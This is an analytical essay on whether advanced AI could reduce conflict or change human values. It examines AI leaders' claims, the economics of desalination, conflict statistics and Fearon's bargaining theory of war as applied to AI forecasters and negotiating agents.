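# Whether advanced AI can resolve human conflict or remake human values

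## What is claimed for AI, and the terms needed to judge it

Many people who build artificial intelligence expect it to cure diseases and raise economic output. Some also expect it to reduce conflict between people, and a few hope it will make people better, for instance less selfish. Critics answer that a quarrel over values is not a technical problem and that humanity is not something anyone can redesign. The philosopher John Gray doubts that such quarrels have a solution at all. The argument concerns advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and sometimes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond them. The builders usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have.

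### What the builders have said

Hassabis has voiced the hope more openly than most. When Steven Levy of WIRED asked him in June 2025, he said that AGI would change human behaviour and that he hoped people would become less selfish. In the same interview he forecast an "era of radical abundance" if "everything goes well". *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he expects AGI to solve what he calls root-node problems, such as disease and energy supply, which would open the way to solving many others.

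Two months earlier, Hassabis had explained the mechanism in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). AI would help scientists master nuclear fusion, better batteries or superconductors, and energy would then cost almost nothing. This would make it affordable to take the salt out of sea water, ending shortages of fresh water, and to turn sea water into rocket fuel so that miners could reach the asteroids, though he allowed decades for that part. Competition for resources would no longer be zero-sum, meaning that one party's gain would no longer have to be another's loss. Perrigo objected that land stays finite and that somebody will still amass the wealth from the asteroids. Hassabis partly agreed, saying that scarcity is a major source of conflict but not the only one. He said people will probably still want power, and that this "has to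 be addressed politically".

Nothing in this chain requires anyone to become nicer. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not expect people to organise collective action on climate change quickly enough, and that better technology was the only solution he could see. Here AI stands in for cooperation that people fail to provide. The exchange with Levy went further because it concerned the people themselves, but even there, whether their behaviour changes and whether their values change are separate questions. A farmer who stops fighting over a well once water is free has changed his behaviour, but he may be exactly as selfish as before. To find out, one would have to see what he did when the water ran short again.

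Since then Hassabis has repeated the claim about abundance but said little more about selfishness. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he put radical abundance ten to fifteen years away, if people do AI "right". At Stanford, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he said that humanity would live in a non-zero-sum world for the first time. He called what counts as virtuous, and how people want their society to evolve, an "even harder question", and appealed to philosophers to work on it. Neither conversation addressed whether people would be less selfish. He has since stopped running DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His summary in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* was "It's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana".

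Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more guarded. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour peace or democracy in the way he thought it would favour health and the relief of poverty. He reasoned that conflict has opposing sides and AI can serve either of them. Amodei concluded that people would have to push for the good outcome, and he proposed that a coalition of democracies do so.

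*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 sequel, is darker. He recalls his suggestion that AI could contribute to global peace, but calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he remains optimistic only if AI leaders and governments speak candidly and take the threats more seriously than they do today.

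DeepMind's history supports his point about opposing sides. When Hassabis joined Google, he got the company to pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The pledge no longer holds, and Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to militaries such as those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told Perrigo that this was not a compromise of principle, because the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer assume that democratic values would win. He may well be right about that, but it means that a technology supposed to remove reasons for fighting is reaching the world through parties who are preparing to fight.

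The two men's statements are weak evidence of what will happen, though they are good evidence of what AI's builders hope for. Both men know a great deal about what AI can do, but neither is a specialist in why people go to war, and both have companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that a wish to raise money might be behind some of their messages.

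They also leave open what is supposed to change. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that if AGI is to transform society, "we must decide what transformations we want". He wants the visions to be modest because of what happened in the twentieth century. Cave wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI whose introduction Hassabis co-wrote.

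### Four claims that are easy to run together

Talk of AI bringing peace or improving people can mean any of the following.

1. AI removes the causes of conflict.
2. AI settles the conflicts that remain.
3. AI changes what people value.
4. AI changes human nature, meaning the dispositions that people share whatever their upbringing, such as partiality to their own group.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. For example, two neighbouring countries might quarrel over a river because both need its water and both peoples consider the shrine on an island in the river theirs.

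AI can remove some causes of a conflict without settling the rest. Suppose it makes desalination so cheap that neither country needs the river any longer. The two countries may still fail every time they try to agree about the shrine.

Suppose an AI mediator does find terms for the shrine, with alternating holy days, joint guards, and a fixed share of the pilgrims' fees. Both governments sign and keep their word. AI has then settled the remaining conflict without changing the mind of any worshipper on either bank about whose shrine it is or how much it matters.

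Suppose instead that children in both countries grow up with AI tutors, and that a generation later most people judge such matters by a different standard, caring more about whether worshippers from either bank can pray safely than about who holds title to the island. Their values have changed, but human nature may be the same, because their grandchildren will be born just as ready to side with their own people against others, and a gifted demagogue could set them quarrelling again. AI would have changed human nature only if something, perhaps a drug or an implant that AI helped to design, had altered that readiness in people generally.

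The claims also do not build on one another. People could come to value different things while water stayed scarce, and the change might make matters worse. For example, if the tutors taught each nation to prize its honour more highly, AI would have changed values and brought war closer. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others. A cheap desalination plant would not show whether a mediator can succeed at the shrine, nor would successful mediation show whether people are becoming less selfish.

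The claims also differ in whether they require people to change. Remaking people here means deliberately changing what people in general are disposed to want, according to a plan. Removing the causes of conflict does not require this, and neither does settling a dispute between people who stay as they are. Values have often changed without anyone planning it, and that is not remaking either. A deliberate programme to make humanity less selfish would count as remaking. The critics' charge that humanity cannot be redesigned applies to such a programme, but not to a proposal to reduce conflict by making water cheap.

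Hassabis asserts with some confidence that AI can remove a major cause of conflict, but he leaves the struggle for power to politics. He only hopes that people will become less selfish, and he has not said whether he expects this to come from new values or only from new circumstances.

### Interests, values, and what it means to end a conflict

Whether AI could help with a given conflict depends first on what the conflict is about. In a conflict of interest, the parties want the same limited thing, such as water, territory or a market. They may agree completely about what is good, and they often clash because they agree. AI companies are an example. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that nobody in the industry wants a catastrophe, but that the laboratories are in a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, so all end up worse off than if all had held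 back. He sees a race between the United States and China as well as one between the companies.

In a conflict of value, the parties disagree about what is good, right or sacred. Two citizens who disagree about whether the law should allow doctors to help patients die would still disagree if both became rich, because they are not competing for resources.

Real disputes are often both kinds of conflict at once. The dispute over the island in the river is a conflict of interest because two peoples want the same limited thing, but they want it because they hold different beliefs about the sacred. Such cases are hard to classify from outside, and the parties may describe a fight over land as a fight over principle, or the reverse. So anyone who says that AI will deal with "conflict" should say which part of a dispute it is meant to address.

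"Ending a conflict" can also mean two things. A conflict is resolved when the parties no longer have reason to fight, and contained when they still have reason but do not fight. France and Germany fought over Alsace and Lorraine in 1870, 1914 and 1940. That conflict is resolved, because the border is now settled and neither state has any reason to send troops across it. The conflict between North and South Korea is contained. They have had an armistice since 1953 but no peace treaty, and their reasons for fighting remain, but large armies and powerful allies prevent most of the violence.

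A conflict has usually been contained rather than resolved if fighting would resume once the guards left. Containment lasts only as long as someone maintains it, but it is still valuable. Koreans who have lived since 1953 without a second general war have had most of the benefits of peace. But a forecast that AI will contain conflicts is much weaker than a forecast that it will resolve them, and it raises the awkward question of who controls the guards.

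The remaining terms describe a person's psychology. A value is a lasting standard by which someone judges many different things. An attitude is a person's support for or opposition to one particular thing. A belief, as used here, is a view about a matter of fact. For example, a woman might oppose a desalination plant on her coast. Her opposition is an attitude. It rests on her belief that the plant's brine will kill the fish, and on her value that people ought not to destroy living things for convenience. She judges motorways and meat by the same standard.

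If an AI model shows her good evidence that the brine is harmless, she may drop her opposition the same afternoon. Her belief and attitude have changed, but her value has not, and that value is why the evidence mattered to her. A researcher who surveyed her only about the plant would see a large shift and might report that AI had changed what she cares about. To show a change of value, the researcher would have to find that she also judged the motorway and the hedge differently, and still did so months later. This much harder test is easy to forget when someone claims that AI has changed people's minds.

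### Earlier predictions of peace through technology

People once had similar hopes for the telegraph. In August 1858 the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic linked Ireland and Newfoundland. In *The Story of the Telegraph*, published that year, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that old prejudices and hostilities could not survive now that nations had such an instrument for exchanging thought. The cable failed within weeks, and engineers completed a lasting one in 1866. In 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, who wanted war with France, shortened a telegram from the spa town of Ems so that it read like an insult and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week.

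Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, told *Technical World Magazine* in October 1912 that the wireless era would make war impossible, because it would make war ridiculous. The First World War began less than two years later, and navies on both sides used radio to fight it. In November 1997 CNN reported that Nicholas Negroponte, then director of the MIT Media Lab, expected the internet to bring world peace by breaking down national borders. He said that in twenty years children would not know what nationalism was. By 2017 Britain had voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump had become US president on the slogan "America First".

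The record of these forecasts is embarrassing. Marconi understood radio as well as anyone alive, but that did not help him foresee what governments would do with it. The forecasts also all assumed, without examining it, that people fight because they are far apart or know too little about each other. Faster messages would help if that were true, but Bismarck already knew the French well, and the telegraph let him provoke them sooner.

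But these three examples prove less than people who quote them often think. They were not chosen at random; people remember them because they failed. A fair count would include every technology that somebody expected to bring peace, including any that did some good. A war after 1858 does refute the forecast that the telegraph would end hostility, but the telegraph may still have made wars fewer than they would otherwise have been.

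The telegraph, radio and the internet are all means of communication, so their record gives good reason to doubt that talking with AI, or through it, will by itself make enemies understand each other. Their record is much less relevant to Hassabis's argument, which depends on the price of energy and water. Rejecting that argument requires showing that people would keep fighting even if energy and water were plentiful, and Marconi's mistake about radio is not evidence of that.

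## Whether abundance would remove the causes of conflict

Hassabis argues that if AI helps make energy almost free, other goods would become cheap too, because it takes energy to extract, manufacture and move them. A country or faction would then gain little by seizing goods from a rival, so, he argues, rivals would fight less.

The argument that cheap energy would remove the causes of conflict holds only if energy is the main thing that makes goods expensive, and if the things people kill each other for are among the goods that would get cheaper.

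### What free energy would do to the price of water

Hassabis's example, fresh water, can be checked against published figures. Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force sea water through a membrane that holds back the salt. This takes about 2.5 to 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic metre of water, according to the International Energy Agency's *Wired for water*, and the best modern plants need less. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie, in *How much energy does desalinisation use?*, gives about 20 kWh for the 1970s and 2.5 to 3.5 kWh for today. She uses 3.5 kWh in her calculations to avoid understating the energy needed.

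At $0.13 per kWh, the average American price in 2023, the electricity for a cubic metre of desalinated water costs about $0.45. In California, where power is roughly twice as expensive, it costs about $0.90. Ritchie takes energy to be about a third of the full cost, which makes the water around $1.50 at the average price and $2 in California. Free energy would therefore cut the cost by between a third and a half, leaving roughly a dollar per cubic metre for building the plant, replacing membranes, paying staff and other expenses.

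Desalination costs much less at the cheapest plants. *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology* (Casañas Gonzalez, García Molina and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost at some plants at around $0.50 per cubic metre, a third of the price in the 1990s, with electricity making up 45 to 55 per cent. (Two of the four authors list an affiliation with Dow, whose membranes the paper discusses.) Free energy would therefore leave a cost of about $0.25 per cubic metre. The lowest bid for Dubai's new Hassyan plant was about $0.37 per cubic metre, according to *Hassyan Seawater Reverse-Osmosis Project*, a page from the city's water and power authority, DEWA. That is less than Ritchie's figure for the electricity alone at American prices, so the bidder must have expected much cheaper power.

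About half the cost of even the cheapest desalinated water comes from things other than energy, which contradicts Hassabis's claim to Perrigo that desalination is "just energy and sea water". He could answer that AI will also design better membranes and robots will build the plants. Perhaps they will, but then the forecast depends on cheap construction as well as cheap energy.

Whether the remaining cost matters depends on what the water is for. Ritchie calculates that three litres of desalinated drinking water a day would cost a person about $2.30 a year. The World Health Organization's minimum for all household needs, 50 litres a day, would cost about $38 a year. Most Europeans would hardly notice that expense, but it is nineteen days' income for someone living on $2 a day.

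Supplying farms with desalinated water is much harder. Farming takes about 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw, and growing a kilogram of wheat, which sells for around $0.22, uses about 650 litres. If all of that came from the sea at the Hassyan price, the water would cost $0.24, more than the wheat. If free energy cut the price to $0.25 per cubic metre, as it might, the water would cost $0.16, still nearly three-quarters of the wheat's price. Ritchie, using British electricity prices, finds that the water would cost three times as much as the wheat.

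Free energy would make drinking water plentiful for anyone who lives near a coast and has pipes, but it would not by itself give a dry country cheap water for its staple crops. According to the IEA, desalination currently meets less than 1 per cent of the world's water withdrawals.

### Water and control on the Nile

Ethiopia inaugurated the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025. Egypt lies downstream and gets more than nine-tenths of its fresh water from the Nile. Most of the river's water comes from rain on the Ethiopian highlands. A 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan allots Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of Nile water a year. Ethiopia was not a party to the treaty and does not accept it.

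Egypt would need about 194 terawatt-hours of electricity a year to replace that whole share with desalinated seawater, at 3.5 kWh per cubic metre. This is roughly how much the IEA expects desalination to add to global electricity demand by 2035. The water would cost about $20 billion a year at the Hassyan price, and perhaps half that if energy were free.

But Egypt would not have to replace the whole river, because a hydroelectric dam lets water through once it has turned the turbines. Egypt fears that Ethiopia will hold water back during a run of dry years. If Ethiopia held back ten billion cubic metres in one such year, desalination could make up the loss for less than $4 billion at the Hassyan price, provided the plants were already built. Much of Egypt's farmland lies in the delta, close to the sea. Hassabis's argument works quite well for this part of the dispute.

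The rest of the quarrel is about control. Egypt wants a binding agreement on how much water Ethiopia must release in a drought. Ethiopia refuses to let another state decide how it runs a dam that is on its own territory and that it paid for partly by selling bonds to its citizens. Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan had negotiated for more than a decade without reaching such an agreement when the dam opened. Cheap water would not settle who has the right to decide, but it would lower the stakes, because a government that can water its fields without the river has less reason to threaten war over who regulates it. It is hard to guess how far Egypt would then relax, since states often defend rights they have little practical use for.

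Israel and Jordan came close to testing whether abundance would remove the causes of conflict. They planned a solar farm in Jordan that would send power to Israel in return for desalinated water. *Challenges and Solutions for Global Water Scarcity* (Shemer, Wald and Semiat, June 2023) called the plan a prominent example of cooperation across borders. Jordan remained just as short of water and the technology worked, but that November, with Israel at war in Gaza, Jordan's foreign minister said his country would not sign.

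Desalination can make a country less vulnerable to neighbours upstream, but it can also create new places from which an enemy can control the water supply. Any neighbour with missiles may be able to threaten the plants. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kuwait depend on desalination for almost all their municipal water. The IEA reports that after hostilities broke out in the region in February 2026, an attack on a plant on Iran's Qeshm island affected the supply to 30 villages, and a strike in Bahrain damaged another plant. Some authorities keep reserves, but these may last only days or weeks.

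### What abundance cannot multiply

Some things stay scarce however much an economy produces. The economist Fred Hirsch explained why in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the idea of positional goods. The value of a positional good, such as rank, depends on having more of it than others do. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A university degree helps its holder get a good job when few applicants have one. If everyone gets a degree, employers ask for a second, and applicants spend more years studying for the same jobs.

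Hirsch also thought that this competition would intensify as people grew richer. People who have enough to eat turn their efforts to what they still lack, and a growing part of that is positional. If he was right, abundance would shift some rivalry from necessities to status. Military strength is also positional, because it depends on how a state's forces compare with those of its rivals. If cheap energy and AI allow two hostile states to double their arsenals, both will have spent heavily without becoming safer.

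Political power cannot grow with output either. Two parties cannot both govern the same country on their own terms, however rich it is. Hassabis conceded this when he left the desire for power to politics. Wealth also cannot duplicate a particular place. A second Jerusalem could not be built, even in a world rich enough to build any number of temples. Such places are hard to divide, and some people will not trade them for any amount of money.

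Wars are often fought over these goods. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict involving a state when the parties contest government or territory and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reported 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) reported 61 in 2024 and 59 in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), also using UCDP data, gives more than 255,000, so the exact toll is uncertain.

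UCDP defines conflicts only as disputes over government or territory, so it records a group that rebels because its wells are dry as contesting one of those. The total of 65 conflicts therefore doesn't show how many began with scarcity, and answering that requires looking at the individual cases.

Eight conflicts in 2025 were between states, up from two in 2023, and cheap electricity or fresh water probably would not have prevented any of them. WKNO's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists all eight. The deadliest was the war between Russia and Ukraine, which accounted for about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths. Russia already had more land than any other country and exported energy on a vast scale. Thailand and Cambodia fought along a border where both claim ancient temples. India and Pakistan fought after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir.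 India had responded to the killings by suspending the treaty that shares out the Indus rivers, so water was used as a weapon in that conflict but did not cause it. The other five were Israel's conflicts with Iran, in Syria and in Yemen, fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis.

The other 57 conflicts took place within states, where poverty may matter much more. The long-run trend does not show whether it does. Average income worldwide has more than quadrupled since 1950 and the number of conflicts is at a record high, but there are also many more states and people.

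### The evidence on income and war

Poor countries have far more civil wars than rich ones. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, covers 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, a period in which 127 civil wars began. Among countries with similar population, terrain, ethnic diversity and other conditions, $1,000 less income per head was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. A country at the tenth percentile of income had about an 18 per cent chance of a new civil war within a decade, compared with about 1 per cent for a country at the ninetieth percentile.

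Fearon and Laitin took low income to be mainly a sign of a weak state and did not conclude that money itself keeps people peaceful, so these numbers support Hassabis less than they first seem to. A poor government has weak police and few roads into the hills, so a small band of rebels can survive there. On this reading, rich countries have contained their conflicts at least as much as they have resolved them, and cheap goods would do little to prevent war in a country whose government remained weak. Fearon and Laitin also found that oil exporters had more than twice the odds of civil war of other countries with the same income. Their explanation was that rulers who live on oil money need not build the administration that collecting taxes requires.

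Comparisons between countries have another weakness, because war also makes countries poor. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to avoid this problem in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004) by using rainfall in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Low rainfall reduces income in economies that depend on rain-fed farming, and civil conflict does not cause droughts. So they looked only at the changes in growth that rainfall could account for. When growth fell by five percentage points, the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year rose by about half.

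The economist Antonio Ciccone disputed this in 2011. He argued that the result came from unusually heavy rain two years before a conflict, which makes the following year look like a drought by comparison, and he found no link between rainfall and conflict in later data. The study by Miguel and his co-authors is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Even if it is right, it concerns sudden losses of income, so its lesson for AI would be about the transition to abundance. According to Lichtenberg (2026), Hassabis expects this transition to be turbulent and to last about a decade. If millions of people lost their wages during it, the promise of cheap fusion later would not protect them from the effect the study claimed to find.

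*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, may be the most useful study for judging whether abundance from AI would reduce conflict. It compares how violence in Colombia's civil war changed between 1988 and 2005 in municipalities that grow coffee and in those that produce oil, as world prices for each moved. Between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by about two-thirds. Dube and Vargas estimate that this led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks and 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee municipality, relative to places that grew none. The pattern for oil was the opposite. When its price rose, paramilitary attacks increased by about 14 per cent more in the average oil municipality than elsewhere.

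Coffee and oil differ in who gets the money. Coffee needs many workers, so a higher price raises wages, and workers then give up more if they join an armed group. Oil needs few workers. A higher oil price instead filled municipal treasuries, which gave armed groups something worth stealing. This pattern may not hold everywhere. In a 2014 study of export prices across developing countries, Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that price changes had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out.

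### Who would receive the wealth

AI could resemble either coffee or oil. If it makes nurses, builders and farmers more productive and they keep their jobs, their wages rise and they have more to lose by fighting, as in a coffee boom. If it does their work for them, the income goes to whoever owns the models, data centres and power stations. That is much closer to oil, which brings in a lot of revenue but employs few people.

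AI wealth could encourage conflict more than oil wealth does, because AI that replaces workers would lower what many people can earn, whereas higher oil prices did not put Colombia's coffee pickers out of work. There would then be more wealth to fight over, and armed groups could hire recruits for less. But AI wealth could also be harder to seize. Although an armed band can extort money from a town hall, it would struggle to run a captured data centre, which needs engineers and a steady supply of chips. It would gain more by capturing the state that taxes or owns the AI, so a struggle over AI wealth would probably become a struggle over government.

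James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that abundance would bring a struggle over distribution. Hassabis has not really answered this objection. In 2022 he told Perrigo that radical abundance should leave "less room for inequality". When Perrigo suggested in 2025 that sharing the wealth would take a major political revolution, Hassabis said that he had not spent much time on the question, though he probably should, and that top economists should be thinking about it.

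A better reply to Hughes than the one Hassabis gave is that a struggle over distribution need not be violent. Rich democracies fight over taxes and pensions at every election, with almost no deaths. Growth also makes such struggles easier to settle, because a government can compensate the losers and still leave the winners richer than before. In western Europe, the parties of workers and owners sometimes fought in the streets between the world wars, but after 1945, as incomes rose quickly, they mostly bargained over wages and welfare. Growth was one reason for the change, because it gave them much more to bargain with.

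This is a good reply, but it depends on the losers having some way to make the winners share. European workers could strike, and employers needed them back. Perrigo made a similar point to Hassabis, saying that citizens in the West had won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis answered "Maybe", and wondered whether people would have to develop something better than democracy.

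If he is right about the technology, societies should settle who owns AI and how governments tax it while employers still need workers. Later, people who don't own AI might have to rely on the generosity of those who do. Such a society could still be peaceful, particularly if the owners were generous. But if people stayed quiet only because they had no way to fight, their conflict with the owners would be contained rather than resolved.

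## Why informed rivals still fight, and what AI changes in their bargaining

However rich the world became, rivals would still have to divide territory and political power. Both would usually gain by doing this without fighting, because war kills people and destroys some of what the two sides want. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why leaders who know this still fail to settle. People hope that AI will help rivals judge each other's strength, check each other's promises and find acceptable terms, and Fearon's model helps show when such help would prevent a war.

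Fearon set aside two causes of war that he thought important: leaders who act irrationally, and leaders who profit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An AI adviser might correct some errors of judgement, but it would do little about a ruler who needs an enemy to stay in power, and it might well help him.

### The bargaining model

Two states, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War also causes losses of c_A for A and c_B for B, measured on the same scale as the prize. On average, A gets p − c_A from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer peace to fighting if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B, which is called the bargaining range.

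Suppose that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6, and that war would cost A and B 0.1 (c_A) and 0.15 (c_B) of the prize. A can then expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.25, so the war would destroy a quarter of the prize. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting, and the width of that range equals their combined costs. This result holds only if the prize can be finely divided and neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake.

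Now suppose A believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. After costs, A expects 0.6 from fighting and will accept nothing less. B expects 0.45, so it will leave A at most 0.55. No division is acceptable to both, even though the true probability may still be 0.6, in which case giving A a share of 0.65 would leave both better off than war. They fight because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined costs of 0.25.

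If both governments trusted the same AI forecast, this disagreement would disappear. But AI could also make disagreements more dangerous by reducing what each side loses by fighting. If autonomous weapons halved both sides' losses, the bargaining range would shrink to 0.125, and a much smaller disagreement would be enough to close it.

### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals could avoid such errors by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

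In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. It would have accepted a compromise, but it could not convince the Russians that they were overconfident. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and to prove it Japan would have had to reveal its plan of attack, which would have ruined the plan.

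Rivals also hide how much they are willing to suffer. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia would have said much the same if it had no intention of fighting, and the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A government may even run the risk knowingly. Suppose that p is still 0.6 and c_A is still 0.1, but B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. If A demands 0.65, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.85, B will accept only if its cost is high, and will otherwise fight. The larger demand gives A 0.85 half the time and a war worth 0.5 half the time, an average of 0.675. This is better than a certain 0.65, so A rationally accepts an even chance of war. Asking B about its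 costs would not help, because B would always claim that they were low. B can make the claim believable by, for instance, mobilising troops, but such signals make war more likely.

Fearon suspected that flawed reasoning might cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders would become less confident of winning whenever a rival refused to back down, and he knew of no clear case of this. AI forecasting systems that reason better from evidence available to both sides could therefore remove a cause of war. They would help less if each government relied on its own system, fed it secret information and distrusted its rival's.

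Better but still imperfect intelligence can also make war more likely. Suppose that A puts the chance that B's cost is high at 40 per cent. The bold demand would bring A an average of only 0.64, so A makes the safer demand and there is no war. A then acquires an AI system that analyses intercepted messages. Four times in ten, the system raises A's estimate to 70 per cent, and otherwise it lowers it to 20 per cent. At 70 per cent, A makes the bold demand, and B fights in three of every ten such cases. The risk of war has risen from zero to 12 per cent, although A's information is better and its estimates are accurate on average. Perfect information would bring the risk back to zero.

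An AI system observing from outside would also be limited in how well it could predict these wars. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Rivals adjust their offers to whatever they can both observe, so war tends to result from something they could not observe. A forecaster might identify the dangerous disputes but not which of them would end in war.

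Verification addresses the problem more directly. An AI inspector could read both sides' military secrets, report only the odds of victory and then be erased. In principle, it could have told the Russians that they were overconfident without showing them Japan's plan. But both governments would have had to trust whoever built it and believe that the other's files were genuine. The odds would also have revealed some information, since a Russian general who heard "fifty-fifty" would have started looking for the weakness.

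### Bargaining through AI agents

Several writers expect AI to make bargaining much easier. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their differences privately if finding each other, negotiating and enforcing a deal cost nothing. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes that everyone have an AI agent to do this work. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would quote diesel truck operators a price for using the family's street. A delivery firm's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed the quickest way to hospital, the agents would waive the charge.

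This could settle many disputes that now go to court or to the town council. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has published a programme thesis by Obadia (2026) with a similar aim, in which agents would negotiate and verify on people's behalf. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but warn that they could also congest markets and obscure prices. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open question.

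Krier's proposal is poorly suited to wars. A few governments with embassies and telephones can already talk as much as they like, so difficulty communicating rarely stops them from settling. It may matter more in a civil war with dozens of factions. Agents also bargain from rights that are already assigned. If the family has a right to clean air, the firm must pay, and if the firm has a right to the road, the family must. Krier leaves the assignment of rights to law and democratic politics, but rivals on the edge of war often disagree about who has which rights. If the firm refuses to pay, he wants a court to make it. He concedes that nobody can enforce a contract against a ruler in the same way, though he hopes public records would discourage cheating. He mentions disputes between states only as something agents might help with one day.

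Negotiation also has a mathematical limit. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a seller who knows the lowest price she would take and a buyer who knows the highest price he would pay. Neither knows the other's figure, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both parties may misreport their figures, both may walk away and no outsider contributes money. The seller can gain by overstating her figure and the buyer by understating his, so some worthwhile sales fail. If each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 above the seller's. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable and account for only about 16 per cent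 of the possible gains.

The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, so even better AI negotiators cannot avoid its limits. Krier describes rules under which people do best by stating the true minimum they would accept. Such rules exist, but under the theorem's conditions they must miss some deals that would benefit both sides or draw on outside money.

Rivals facing war are slightly better off than the buyer and seller, because they know that some deal beats fighting. If they agree on the odds and only their costs are secret, a mediator can propose giving A the share p, which both will accept whatever their costs. Secret strength is harder to handle. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one nine times in ten, and two equally strong states have even chances. A strong state that cannot see its rival's strength then expects to win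 70 per cent of the time. With the costs used earlier, a strong A wants a share of at least 0.6 and a strong B wants at least 0.55.

A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give each state the same average share whether it was strong or weak, because otherwise a weak state would claim to be strong. It would therefore have to promise A 0.6 and B 0.55, which together exceed the whole prize. This problem arises only because the procedure relies on what the states report about themselves. An AI system that could check their strength would do more for peace than one that was merely good at proposing terms.

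### Goods that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as the Spanish throne, which started the quarrel behind Bismarck's Ems telegram. Fearon accepted that an indivisible good could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he doubted that it often does. States can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Sicilian mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them.

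AI could help rivals find a deal because it can search far more combinations of payments and concessions than a team of diplomats can. But Fearon thought domestic politics usually rules out such deals. No Spanish government could have let the two princes reign in alternate years, however fair the schedule. People may also take an offer of payment as an insult when it concerns a sacred value, meaning one they refuse to trade for material gain.

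Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, and A's chance of winning is 0.6, the same as in a war. Both prefer the draw because it avoids the losses of fighting. But if B wins, A is left with nothing, while a war is still worth 0.5 to A after those losses, so A has reason to fight. AI could run a draw that nobody could rig, but the deal would still depend on the loser accepting the result.

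### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon illustrated commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

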